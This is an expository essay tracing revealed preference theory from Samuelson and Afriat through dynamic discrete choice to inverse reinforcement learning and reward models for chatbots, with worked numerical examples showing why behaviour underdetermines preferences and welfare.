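# Revealed preference and the limits of inferring human values from behaviour

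## How economists came to read preferences from choices

Revealed preference is the method of inferring people's preferences from their choices, on the assumption that people choose what they prefer. The American economist Paul Samuelson proposed it in 1938 as a new basis for the theory of consumer demand. Economists have since used it to predict what people will buy and to judge which policies leave people better off. Computer scientists make much the same assumption in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), where they infer an agent's goals from its behaviour.

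A woman on a diet buys a slice of cake on her way home. She may have weighed the pleasure of eating it against the diet and decided that she wanted the cake. Her self-control may have failed, so that she bought something she would, on calm reflection, rather have left in the shop. Or a wrong label may have led her to believe that the cake contained no sugar. The receipt looks the same in each case. The forecast may be the same too, since if she passes the bakery tomorrow, equally hungry and with the same label in front of her, she will probably buy cake again. But the best way to help her depends on why she bought it. If she wants the cake, a friend should leave her alone. If her self-control failed, the friend might suggest another way home, and if the label misled her, the friend should tell her what is in the cake.

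A *preference* ranks one option against another. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) gives the standard definition, under which preferences are complete (the person can compare any two options) and transitive (if she ranks cake at least as high as fruit, and fruit at least as high as yoghurt, she ranks cake at least as high as yoghurt). A *utility function* represents those preferences by giving higher numbers to better outcomes. Only the order of the numbers matters here, so scores of 3, 2 and 1 for cake, fruit and yoghurt represent the same preferences as scores of 90, 5 and 4. A *reward function* is machine learning's counterpart of utility. It assigns a number to each action in each situation, such as buying cake when hungry at six in the evening. A *policy* specifies what an agent does in every situation, or how likely it is to take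 each action.

Utility and reward functions describe what the dieter wants, while her policy describes what she does. An observer sees only what she does, so whether he can infer what she wants depends on *identification*, or whether unlimited data of a given kind would leave only one possible answer. He can learn very little from a single receipt, but it is much less obvious what he could learn from a lifetime of them.

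### Demand theory without utility

The economists who founded modern demand theory in the 1870s, including William Stanley Jevons and Léon Walras, thought of utility in terms of pleasure and pain. Hands's *The Road to Rationalization* describes the later history as a series of attempts to bring the theory closer to something observable. In the 1930s and 1940s economists gave up on measuring pleasure and kept only the consumer's ranking of bundles of goods, with no measure of how much the consumer preferred one to another. This ranking was still in the consumer's mind, so economists could not observe it directly.

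Samuelson, then a doctoral student at Harvard, argued in *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour* (1938) that this reform had not gone far enough. Once economists stopped believing in utility as a psychological quantity, using it to explain behaviour became circular. The shopper bought the cake because it gave her more utility than the fruit, and the evidence that it did was that she bought it. The newer theory instead used indifference curves, which join the bundles a consumer ranks as equal. Economists who used it assumed that the curves have a particular shape, so that the more cake she already has, the less fruit she will give up for another slice. Samuelson asked why anyone should believe this, except because it leads to plausible-looking demand functions. Nobody learns the slope of an indifference curve by introspection any more than the size of a utility.

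Samuelson started from prices and quantities and placed conditions directly on what people buy. According to Alan Isaac's lecture notes on consumer theory, he hoped to free the subject "from any vestigial traces of the utility concept". Ten years later, in *Consumption Theory in Terms of Revealed Preference* (1948), he explained that an economist can infer which bundles a person prefers by comparing their costs at different prices, "if there is such a consistent pattern". He also credited Ian Little of Oxford with proving that, for two goods and with enough well-chosen observations, the data trace out a curve exactly equivalent to the indifference curve that the method was meant to avoid.

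Historians disagree about whether Samuelson ever wanted to abolish utility. Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, calls the view that he did misleading, and says Samuelson advocated a ranking-based utility theory from about mid-1938, only months after his article appeared. Isaac likewise notes that by 1947 Samuelson accepted that the choice-based and utility-based approaches could complement each other.

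The biographical dispute matters less than a lasting ambiguity in the method. Some economists have used "revealed preference" to replace talk about preferences with talk about choices alone. Others have used it to mean a technique for discovering preferences that exist apart from choices. Hands (2014), in *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory*, treats it as a broad programme that contains several sharply different theories. The difference affects what anyone can say about the dieter. If her preference is just her choice, it makes no sense to say that she chose against her preference. An economist who calls the purchase a lapse or a mistake has to assume that she has a preference the purchase could fail to match.

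### The consistency axioms

Economists need a rule for inferring preferences from purchases. If a shopper buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another at the same prices, they say the bundle she bought is *revealed preferred* to the other. If the other bundle was cheaper, they call the revealed preference strict. Her purchase doesn't show how she ranks bundles she couldn't afford, because she never had the chance to turn them down.

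Samuelson's 1938 condition, now known as the weak axiom of revealed preference, forbids direct contradictions. If a shopper buys one bundle when she could afford another, she must never buy the second when she could afford the first.

In an example with two goods, (4, 1) stands for four units of the first and one of the second. At prices (1, 2), a shopper buys (4, 1), which costs 4 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 6. At prices (2, 1), she buys (1, 4), which also costs 6. Each time, the other bundle would have cost 9, and spending 6 does not show that she could have afforded it. Neither purchase therefore reveals a preference for one bundle over the other, so her choices are consistent.

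With the bundles swapped, she buys (1, 4) for 9 at prices (1, 2), when (4, 1) would have cost only 6. At prices (2, 1), she buys (4, 1) for 9, when (1, 4) would have cost 6. Her choices violate the weak axiom because on each trip she turns down a cheaper bundle that she buys on the other trip.

Contradictions can also arise in longer chains of choices. In 1950 the Dutch economist Hendrik Houthakker strengthened Samuelson's condition to exclude them. Under his strong axiom, no chain of revealed preferences between different bundles, of any length, may lead back to its starting point. The strengthening makes no difference when there are only two goods. Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock, in *Transitivity of preferences*, trace the first formal statement of this fact to a 1958 paper by Rose. The following purchases show that it does matter with three goods. Bundle A is (2, 0, 1), B is (1, 2, 0)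 and C is (0, 1, 2).

| Prices | Bundle bought | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cost of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 4) | A | 6 | 5 | 10 |
| (4, 1, 2) | B | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| (2, 4, 1) | C | 5 | 10 | 6 |

The shopper spends 6 each time. She buys A when she could have bought B, B when she could have bought C, and C when she could have bought A. No two of these purchases contradict each other, so she passes the weak axiom, but the three together form a cycle, so she fails the strong axiom. No utility function that rises with the quantities could represent these choices, because A would need a higher utility than B, B than C, and C than A.

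The strong axiom is a little too strict for people who are sometimes indifferent. Someone who does not care which of two equally priced brands of tea she drinks might buy one on Monday and the other on Tuesday. Her choices break the strong axiom, although her preferences could be perfectly orderly. They satisfy the generalised axiom of revealed preference, which Hal Varian formulated in 1982. It permits circles made up entirely of ties and forbids only those with at least one strict step, where the shopper turned down a bundle that was cheaper than the one she bought.

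### What Afriat's theorem delivers

Anyone who maximises a utility function that rises with the quantities of goods will satisfy the generalised axiom. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat in effect proved the converse, which is far less obvious, by showing that satisfying the axiom is the only observable consequence of maximising utility in this setting.

The data that go in are a finite list of purchases. For each purchase t the economist records the prices pₜ and the bundle xₜ, and writes pₜ · x for the cost of any bundle x at those prices. The test is the generalised axiom. According to Afriat's theorem, as Dziewulski and colleagues set it out, the purchases pass the test exactly when there are numbers uₜ and positive numbers λₜ, one of each for every purchase, such that for every pair of purchases s and t

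uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ · (xₛ − xₜ).

Here uₜ is the utility that the economist assigns to bundle xₜ, and λₜ is a rate for converting money into utility at the time of purchase t. A computer can look for such numbers with linear programming, a standard and fast technique. Once it has found them, a complete utility function comes out:

U(x) = the smallest, over all purchases t, of uₜ + λₜ pₜ · (x − xₜ).

This function fits the data because it gives each bundle the shopper bought at least as high a value as any other bundle she could have bought for the same money or less. The inequalities guarantee that U gives each purchased bundle xₜ exactly the value uₜ. For any bundle that costs no more than xₜ at prices pₜ, the expression for purchase t is at most uₜ. U is the smallest of the expressions for all the purchases, so it is also at most uₜ for that bundle.

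In the example of the consistent shopper, each bundle would have cost 3 more than the one she chose. The inequalities become u₂ ≤ u₁ + 3λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ + 3λ₂. Setting both utilities to 6 and both rates to 1 satisfies them, and for a units of the first good and b of the second the formula gives

U(a, b) = the smaller of a + 2b and 2a + b.

Both of her purchases score 6, the most she could get for her money. If she had bought the bundles the other way round, each difference in cost would be −3, and the inequalities would require each utility to be lower than the other. No numbers can meet that requirement, so her choices would correctly fail the test.

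Afriat's result also bears on Samuelson's complaint that nobody had grounds to believe indifference curves bend in the conventional way. The function U is continuous, strictly increasing and concave, so its indifference curves have that shape. The theorem shows that if any preferences without a point of complete satisfaction fit a finite set of purchases at fixed prices, preferences with conventional curves fit them too. Data of this kind could therefore neither refute nor confirm the assumption that Samuelson wanted to see justified.

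### What passing the test establishes

A shopper who passes the test has shown that some utility function fits her choices, but not which one. In the worked example, the economist could instead set u₁ = 6 and u₂ = 8 and leave both rates at 1. The inequalities still hold, and the formula now gives the smaller of a + 2b and 2a + b + 2. This function also makes each purchase the best she could afford, but it ranks (1, 4) above (4, 1), whereas the earlier function ranked them equal. Exchanging the roles of the two goods gives a third function, which ranks (4, 1) higher. All three functions fit both purchases. She never had to choose between the two bundles, so her purchases don't reveal how she ranks them, and the test was easy for her to pass.

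More purchases at more varied prices would narrow the possibilities, but only if economists first make some assumptions about preferences. Dziewulski and colleagues point out that if preferences are unrestricted, every set of purchases passes, including the swapped one. A person who is indifferent between all bundles can buy anything, so a utility function that gives every bundle the same number fits any set of purchases. To rule this out, economists assume that the shopper is never fully satisfied, so that some slightly different bundle would always suit her better. That is usually reasonable for a week's groceries, but it is still a belief about what people want that does not come from the receipts.

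Economists also assume that a shopper's tastes stay the same between purchases. A shopper who buys the swapped bundles may have made a mistake, misread a price, or lost her taste for the first good since her last visit. Afriat later proposed a measure of how inconsistent a shopper's choices are. It treats a rejected bundle as a real alternative only if it cost less than some fraction of what she spent, and the score is the largest fraction at which the contradictions disappear. The shopper who buys the swapped bundles spends 9 when the other bundle would have cost 6, so her score is two-thirds. The score measures the size of the inconsistency but doesn't identify its cause. Sippel reports in *An Experiment on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour* that subjects often violated the axioms under controlled conditions.

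### Predicting demand and judging welfare

For many purposes it does not matter that several utility functions fit the same choices. A shop setting prices or a finance ministry planning a tariff wants to know how much people will buy when prices change. *Uncovering Utility Functions from Observed Outcomes* (Grześkiewicz, 2025), which combines revealed preference with inverse reinforcement learning for this purpose, remarks that preferences may be unknown even to the person choosing. A forecaster can accept that, because she uses the utility function as a compact summary of past purchases that helps her predict new ones. She should keep it as long as it predicts well.

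In his 1970 Nobel lecture, Samuelson compared economics with physics. Physicists find it useful to say that a ball rolls down Galileo's inclined plane as if to minimise a certain mathematical quantity, because this helps them predict its motion. Samuelson presented his work on revealed preference as part of the same interest in describing behaviour as the solution to a maximising problem. The comparison is a good defence of using preferences to describe behaviour, but it doesn't support inferring that people are better off with what they choose, since physicists don't infer that the ball is better off at the bottom of the plane.

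Economists do draw that kind of conclusion about people. According to the online library Econlib, Samuelson's original purpose was to tell from a consumer's choices whether a change in prices had left her better off. This fits a little awkwardly with the opening of the 1938 article, which is about circular explanation and unobservable utility, but the method does suit that purpose. Suppose the goods in the worked example are apples and slices of cake, and the shopper is the dieter. An apple costs 1, a slice of cake costs 2, and she spends her 6 on four apples and one slice. Then the price of cake falls to 1. She could now buy her old bundle for 5, but she spends all 6 on three apples and three slices. She has revealed a preference for the new bundle, and on the usual reading cheaper cake has made her better off.

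The receipts support only the claim that she took the new bundle when she could have had the old one. To conclude that the new bundle is better for her, an economist must also assume that she chooses what serves her best among the things she can afford.

Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, distinguish revealed preferences, the tastes that would explain a person's observed actions, from normative preferences, which represent her actual interests. Economists usually assume that the two are identical, an assumption Amartya Sen had already criticised in the 1970s. The assumption is harmless when a ten-year-old picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla, since nobody has grounds for overruling her. Beshears and colleagues contrast her with a worker who puts all her retirement savings into her employer's shares. In surveys, workers on average rate their employer's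 shares as less risky than a diversified fund, which suggests that her investment partly reflects confusion about risk.

In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016), the economist Douglas Bernheim sets out the premises of standard welfare economics: each of us is the best judge of our own well-being, coherent and stable preferences govern our judgments, and those preferences guide our choices, so we seek to benefit ourselves when we choose. These premises are useful because they let economists replace a question that looks like a matter of opinion with one they can answer. If a policy will lead someone to eat a salad instead of a sandwich, economists can ask whether she would choose the salad herself, rather than whether it is good for her.

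Only the premise about coherence has much to do with the axioms. A shopper whose choices contain no cycles, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A, behaves as a person with stable preferences would. She may still be a poor judge of what is good for her, and her choices may not match what she prefers.

In another of Bernheim's examples, a woman called Norma likes bananas best, then apples, then pears. She must choose between a red box, which contains apples, and a yellow box, which contains pears. She looked inside both some time ago but wrongly remembers bananas in the yellow box, so she takes it and gets pears. If her memory never improves and nobody opens the boxes, she will take the yellow one every time. Her choices will satisfy every axiom, and an economist who assigns the yellow box the higher utility will predict them without error. But if he then recommends a policy that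 gives her more yellow boxes, she will get more of the fruit she likes least.

The dieter with the mislabelled cake is in Norma's position. Her ranking of sweet things against her health may be sound, but she applied it to a different cake from the one in the shop. If instead her self-control failed, she knew what she was buying, but the premise that her preferences guide her choices is false. Bernheim's premises all hold, and an economist can infer her welfare from the purchase, only if she wants the cake, all things considered.

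## How machine learning took over the assumption

Consumer theory treats each purchase as a separate choice with no later consequences. But people make many choices because of what they expect to follow. The dieter may walk past the bakery tonight because of how she would feel tomorrow, and a driver may turn left now to reach a faster road in ten minutes. To infer what such people want, an observer has to consider what they expected to happen next. Economists developed methods for doing this in the 1980s, and computer scientists took up the problem in the late 1990s. Both kept the assumption that people choose what best serves their preferences, or come close to doing so.

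### Choices with consequences

Both fields describe such choices with a *Markov decision process*, a model that grew out of the mathematician Richard Bellman's work in the 1950s. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of the two literatures, defines the model by a set of states a person can be in, a set of actions she can take, the reward function r(s, a), a transition probability and a discount factor. The transition probability p(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a leads from state s to state s′. The discount factor β, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

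The value of a state, V(s), is the most reward a person can expect to collect from there onwards. Bellman saw that she can work out the best action today without listing every possible future, as long as she knows the values of the states she might be in tomorrow:

V(s) = the largest, over all actions a, of r(s, a) + β × Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

where the sum runs over all possible next states. This is the *Bellman equation*. The quantity she maximises, usually written Q(s, a), is the value of taking action a now and acting as well as possible afterwards.

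Suppose the dieter gets a reward of 2.5 from buying cake and 2 from walking past. If she buys cake, she is ill the next evening, when her reward is 0 whatever she does, and well again the evening after. Her discount factor is 0.5. Walking past every evening is worth 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … = 4. An evening of illness is worth 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2. Buying cake is therefore worth 2.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 3.5, which is less than 4, so she walks past.

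An economist who treated each evening as a separate purchase would wrongly infer that the dieter enjoys cake less than going without it. To infer correctly, he needs to know how she expects the cake to affect her and how much she cares about tomorrow. Economists usually handle this with further assumptions. They often treat the discount factor as known, and they assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs about what will happen match the true probabilities. The assumption of rational expectations is false if a wrong label has convinced the dieter that the cake contains no sugar.

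### Harold Zurcher's bus engines

Harold Zurcher managed a fleet of buses in Madison, Wisconsin. Every month he decided, for each bus, whether to continue routine maintenance on the engine or pay a large sum to replace it. In 1987 the economist John Rust used these decisions to estimate the payoffs Zurcher was most likely maximising. The course notes *Rust (1987) Part 1* take students through the exercise.

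The Bellman equation generally gives a single best action in each state, so two buses with the same recorded mileage should get the same treatment. Real records always contain exceptions, and one exception would rule out every reward function that made the usual action strictly best. Rust assumed that Zurcher knew things the records left out, such as an odd noise from one engine, and represented this knowledge by adding a private shock to the value of each action. In the model, Zurcher always takes the action with the highest total, but an economist who cannot see the shocks can only assign probabilities to his choices.

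If the shocks are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the probabilities have a simple form:

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) ÷ Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/σ),

where the sum runs over all the available actions. The noise scale σ measures how large the shocks are. Economists call this the logit model. Daniel McFadden had used it in 1973 for one-off choices, and Rust extended it to sequences. Computer scientists call the same formula *softmax*.

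If one option is worth 1 more than the other and the noise scale is 1, the person picks the better option with probability e/(e + 1), or about 73%. A gap of 2 would raise that to 88%. Keeping the gap at 1 but doubling the noise scale would lower it to 62%.

Zurcher also knows that he will see fresh shocks next month and can respond to them. This makes having several options slightly more valuable, so the Bellman equation needs a small change. The value of a state becomes σ × ln Σ exp(Q(s, a)/σ), which is always a little higher than the largest Q, which it replaces. Rust's estimation procedure starts with a guess at the rewards, solves this softened equation and works out how probable Zurcher's actual decisions would have been. It then adjusts the guess and repeats until no other rewards make the decisions more probable.

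Economists do this because they want to predict how people will respond to policies nobody has tried. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily. The tax had varied too little for economists to learn from past sales what a cut would do. In a 2022 study, Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences and used them to simulate the effects of other tax rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol could leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue from cars and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. Like Samuelson's welfare comparisons, the claim that most Danes would be better off depends on inferring what is good for people from what they choose.

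### What Russell took from economics

In reinforcement learning, a machine learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A programmer can easily write a reward for chess, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but will find it much harder to write one for driving well or scrambling an egg. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposed working backwards from behaviour to reward, and presented the problem to machine learning researchers in a three-page conference abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998). He was interested in animals as well as machines, and cited studies of foraging bees, birdsong and the speed at which horses break into a gallop.

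Russell also cites Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 textbook on decisions with several objectives, Thomas Sargent's 1978 estimates of firms' demand for labour over time, and a 1994 paper by Rust on whether people behave as Bellman's principle requires. He does not cite Samuelson, Houthakker or Afriat. His references therefore link him directly to the economists who estimated preferences from sequences of choices, but not to revealed preference theory. Constantin Rothkopf and Christos Dimitrakakis made the comparison with revealed preference theory in 2011.

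Rawat and Rust describe the economics and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) literatures as having "independent origins". That fits their methods well but is too strong for the question they share, since Russell cited Rust. Economists had worked with probabilities from the start, whereas *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave IRL its first algorithms using linear programming. Softmax reached IRL only in 2007, by a route other than economics. Rudolf Kálmán had posed the problem even earlier in control engineering, asking in 1964 which objective would make a given control system optimal.

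The rationality assumption is part of how Ng and Russell define their task, which is to extract a reward function "given observed, optimal behavior".

### From the widest margin to the most random policy

Ng and Russell started by describing every reward function under which the observed policy is optimal, meaning that no other policy would earn more. Suppose an observer knows the dieter's discount factor and that evenings of illness bring her 0. He sees her walk past the bakery every evening she is well. If walking past gives her w and cake gives her c, her policy is worth 2w, and buying cake tonight would be worth c + 0.5w. He can conclude that c is at most 1.5w. Many pairs of numbers meet this condition, including zero for both.

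Ng and Russell suggested choosing the rewards that separate the observed policy most sharply from the alternatives. In the example, the margin is 1.5w − c. Multiplying all the rewards by ten would make it ten times wider, so the observer has to set limits on them, say −1 and 1. The margin is then widest when w = 1 and c = −1. He would conclude that the dieter dislikes cake as much as the scale allows, when in fact she gets more from eating it than from walking past. The widest margin was a convenient way to settle on one answer, but her behaviour gave him no reason to prefer it.

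In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng aimed only to match an expert's performance, "even though we may never recover the expert's reward function". They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, which for a driver might be speed and closeness to the car in front. Suppose an expert's discounted totals are 40 for speed and 3 for closeness, and the unknown weights on these features are a and b. A machine with the same totals earns 40a + 3b, exactly what the expert earns, whatever the weights are, so it doesn't need to learn them.

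This works well for copying a good driver, provided the list of features includes everything the driver cares about. It is less useful for helping the dieter, because if she buys cake when her self-control fails, a machine that matches her totals will buy cake just as often.

Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir brought probability into IRL in 2007. Their Bayesian method starts with a degree of belief in each possible reward function and updates it after each observed action, using softmax to calculate how likely the action would be under that reward function. Suppose the noise scale is 1 and an observer thinks the dieter is equally likely to value buying cake 1 unit more or 1 unit less than walking past. He should be 73% confident that she values buying it more after she does so once, and 95% confident after three purchases in a row.

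According to Rawat and Rust, Ramachandran and Amir also showed that Ng and Russell's margin method is a special case of their own Bayesian method. The margin method gives the most probable reward function for an observer who believed beforehand that most rewards are close to zero. Its seemingly technical tie-breaker is therefore equivalent to a belief about what people value. Oddly, the Bayesian method treats departures from the best action as errors but calculates the value of the future with the ordinary Bellman equation, so the person it describes may make a mistake now but plans as though she will never make another.

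Brian Ziebart and colleagues objected that margin methods treat a demonstration as clearly better than every alternative, when real demonstrations are noisy, sometimes poor, and influenced by things no feature records. Their *maximum entropy* method, published in 2008 and extended in 2010, returns to Abbeel and Ng's idea of matching feature totals. Since many policies have the same totals, they chose the most random one, on the principle that a model should not include any pattern the data do not require. A programmer starts with a guess at the weights, computes the resulting totals, and raises the weight on any feature the expert collects more of, repeating this until the totals match the expert's.

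The resulting policy is again softmax, as a single choice between options worth 1 and 0 illustrates. The person's score is her expected utility plus the entropy of her choice, a standard measure of randomness. Always picking the better option scores 1, because the entropy is zero. Tossing a coin scores 0.5 + 0.69 = 1.19. The highest possible score is 0.73 + 0.58 = 1.31, which she gets by picking the better option 73% of the time, the same rate that Rust's shocks produce.

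Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the match extends to whole sequences of choices. When the shocks average zero and have the same scale as the entropy bonus, Rust's model and the maximum entropy model have the same Bellman equation and the same policy, so they cannot be distinguished using records of states and actions, however long.

### Mistakes or passing tastes

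The formula does not explain why people are unpredictable. Rust attributed it to circumstances that Zurcher could see and the economist could not. Ramachandran and Amir attributed it to error, a reading that became common in AI alignment as *noisy rationality* or *Boltzmann rationality*, in which people choose better options exponentially more often than worse ones but make random mistakes. Taken literally, the maximum entropy method would mean that people like being unpredictable for its own sake. Rawat and Rust find it unclear why anyone would, and the entropy term makes more sense as a mathematical device than as a description of a person.

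*Rational expectation of mistakes and a measure of error-proneness* (Ke, 2018) examines whether to interpret behaviour as error or taste. In a single decision, both readings lead to the same behaviour but imply different gains for the person, as the dieter's walk home shows. Suppose walking past the bakery is worth 1 to her on average, cake is worth 0, and the noise scale is 1. She then buys cake on 27% of evenings.

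If those purchases are mistakes, an evening with the bakery on her route is worth 0.73 × 1 + 0.27 × 0 = 0.73 to her. A friend who sends her home another way raises this to 1. If the purchases instead reflect passing tastes, she buys cake exactly when she wants it more than she wants to walk past. An evening with the bakery on her route is then worth ln(e + 1) = 1.31 on average, and the friend's detour lowers this to 1. The detour therefore leaves her 0.27 better off on the first reading and 0.31 worse off on the second, even though her receipts are the same.

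Ke separates the two readings by looking at an earlier choice, which way she walks. Someone who expects to make mistakes at the bakery has a reason to avoid it, while someone whose tastes vary has a reason to keep it on her route. The test depends on her knowing how often she will slip, which Ke states as an assumption of his model. A dieter who overestimates her self-control might take the bakery route every evening and buy cake she will regret, and an observer would mistake her for someone whose tastes vary.

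### Machines that learn what people want

Russell later made the inference from behaviour to preferences part of a proposal for safe AI. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible* he argued that designers should stop giving machines fixed objectives. A machine should instead aim to satisfy human preferences, begin uncertain what they are, and rely on human behaviour as its ultimate source of information about them. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues had worked out a mathematical version in 2016, in which a person and a robot both receive the person's reward but only the person knows the reward function. Russell does not claim that people always act on their preferences, but his machine still needs a rule connecting preferences to actions, and researchers have often used softmax.

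Other researchers collected human judgments instead of watching people act. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, published in 2020, describes both approaches as part of one trend. Programmers had found that simple reward functions written by hand often led to behaviour they had not intended, so they began having machines learn the reward function instead. Paul Christiano and colleagues did this in 2017 by asking people to compare pairs of short clips of a machine's behaviour, and developers later applied the method to language models.

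To train a chatbot in this way, developers ask people which of two answers is better and fit a *reward model*, a program that gives each answer a score. They usually rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B as

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) ÷ (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))),

where r is the score. This is softmax with two options and a noise scale of 1. If 73 of 100 people prefer A, the best-fitting scores put A ahead of B by 1, and the developers then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly.

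The same ambiguity about randomness arises here across many people. The 27 who preferred B may have read carelessly, in which case A is probably the better answer for them too. Or they may have wanted something different from a chatbot, perhaps a shorter or blunter answer. The scores are the same either way, and a chatbot trained on them will lean towards A even when talking to people who would rather have B.

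### Learning routes from 110 million trips

The assumption can still work well in practice. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) treated the world's roads as a Markov decision process with 200 million states and fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. Nearly all the parameters were adjustments for individual stretches of road. The baseline was predicted travel times with hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads.

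The researchers measured quality by how often the highest-scoring route exactly matched the one the traveller took. In relative terms, the learned rewards improved on the baseline by 15.9% for driving and 24.1% for mopeds and other two-wheelers. The share of exact matches rose from about 43% to about 50% for driving worldwide, and from about 45% to 56% for two-wheelers, which the researchers tested in a smaller set of cities. That is a large improvement for a service that recommends routes all over the world.

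Most of the improvement came from the detailed reward function. In the test cities, Ziebart's method reached 45% accuracy for driving with a simple reward function and 50% with a detailed one. The most accurate version changed the model of how drivers decide. It assumes that they weigh many possible paths over the next ten steps, choosing better ones more often, and take the best route beyond that. Barnes and colleagues suggest this may be closer to how people plan. This version improved accuracy over the next-best IRL method by only 0.4% for driving and 0.2% for two-wheelers.

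The trips came from people who had navigation switched on, and some may have just followed the directions they were given. More fundamentally, the test checks whether the system recommends what people would have done anyway, not whether a different route would have suited them better. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that the system will have learned some rewards that do not reflect what travellers want, even after they filtered out poor-quality trips. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of this kind of research, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) warn that rewards which reproduce today's routes may not predict what drivers will do after a new toll or a road closure.

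Google's map wrongly marked a road in Nottingham as private because there was a gate across it, although the gate was never closed. Drivers kept using the road, so the routing system learned a large positive reward for that stretch, which cancelled out the error and produced the right recommendation. The reward does not show that drivers like roads with gates. If someone began locking the gate, the system would still send drivers towards it under the same reward.

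## What behaviour leaves open even when the person is rational

Suppose an observer can watch a woman for as long as he likes, and she chooses exactly as his model assumes. He knows how likely she is to take each action in every situation, where each action leads and how much she discounts the future. The only thing he doesn't know is her reward function. Econometricians and computer scientists have shown that many different reward functions would still fit everything he sees.

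### Zeros, constants and scale

If a person is perfectly rational, an observer learns from her behaviour only that no other policy would have given her more reward. A reward function that is zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes every action optimal. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) describe another that fits, which rewards her for each action she takes and gives nothing for the alternatives, so that her only aim would be to behave as she already does.

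The observer can't learn the zero point or the units of her rewards either. Adding 5 to every reward raises the value of every policy by the same amount, and multiplying every reward by 10 leaves the policies in the same order.

A noisily rational person reveals more about her preferences than a perfectly rational one. Someone who is indifferent between two options chooses each half the time, so if she chooses one of them 73% of the time, an observer can rule out the all-zero reward. He can also tell how strong her preference is, since with a noise scale of 1, 73% means a gap of 1 and 88% a gap of 2. A perfectly rational person would choose the better option every time, whether the gap was 0.01 or 100. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) find that when people compare sequences of events instead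 of acting, noisy comparisons also determine the reward more closely than perfect ones, though this relies heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data.

The noise scale, however, is unknown. Softmax uses only the ratio of values to noise, so a gap of 1 with a noise scale of 1 produces the same choices as a gap of 10 with a noise scale of 10. An observer predicting one person's choices can set the scale to 1 and measure values relative to it, but the ambiguity matters when comparing people. If Ann picks tea over coffee 73% of the time and Beth does so 88% of the time, Beth may prefer tea twice as strongly as Ann, or just as strongly but with half the noise. An observer can't tell from their choices alone whose preference is stronger.

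### Rewards that cancel out

Even if the observer knows the noise scale, he can't measure enough to determine the woman's rewards. Suppose she can be in 10 situations and has 3 actions in each, so he needs to find 30 rewards. In each situation he can measure three probabilities, but they add up to 1, so the third follows from the other two. He therefore has only 20 independent numbers, which leaves one unknown in each situation.

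Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell had described this freedom in 1999, while studying how programmers could add rewards to speed up a machine's learning without changing the behaviour it ends up with. In their method, *potential shaping*, the programmer gives each state s any number h(s), its potential, and replaces the original reward with

r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + βE[h(s′)] − h(s),

where E[h(s′)] is the average potential of the states that the action might lead to.

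The added terms work like a loan. On her way into a state with a potential of 10, she receives 10 times the discount factor. One step later she pays back 10, which is worth exactly what she received. Along any path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the additions come to

[βh(s₁) − h(s₀)] + β[βh(s₂) − h(s₁)] + β²[βh(s₃) − h(s₂)] + …

and everything cancels except −h(s₀). Every plan that starts from the same state therefore loses the same amount, so the best plan remains the best. For a noisily rational person, the value of each action in state s falls by h(s). This multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the same number, so the probabilities don't change.

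Suppose a woman is either at home or at a shop. She gets a reward of −1 for moving between them and 0 for staying put, and her discount factor is 0.9. The potentials are 0 for home and 10 for the shop.

| Situation and action | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| At home, stay | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 |
| At home, leave | −1 | −1 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 8 |
| At the shop, stay | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 |
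| At the shop, leave | −1 | −1 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −11 |

With the original rewards, she stays wherever she is. The shaped rewards give her 8 for leaving home, but she then loses 1 in every period at the shop. Those losses add up to 10 from the next period onwards, or 9 in today's terms, so the trip is worth 8 − 9 = −1. Staying at home is worth 0, so she stays. If she is noisily rational with a noise scale of 1, she stays put 73% of the time under either set of rewards.

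The original rewards describe someone who finds travelling a slight nuisance and has no feelings about the shop, while the shaped rewards describe someone who loves setting out for the shop and dislikes being there. If she is perfectly rational, she is equally well off in both places under the original rewards, but 10 worse off at the shop under the shaped ones. A relative deciding whether she should live above the shop would want to know which description is true, but he couldn't find out even by watching her for a lifetime, because she would stay put in either case.

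Econometricians reached the same conclusion independently. In 1993 Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller showed how to work backwards from choice probabilities to differences in value:

Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′) = σ × ln[P(a | s) ÷ P(a′ | s)].

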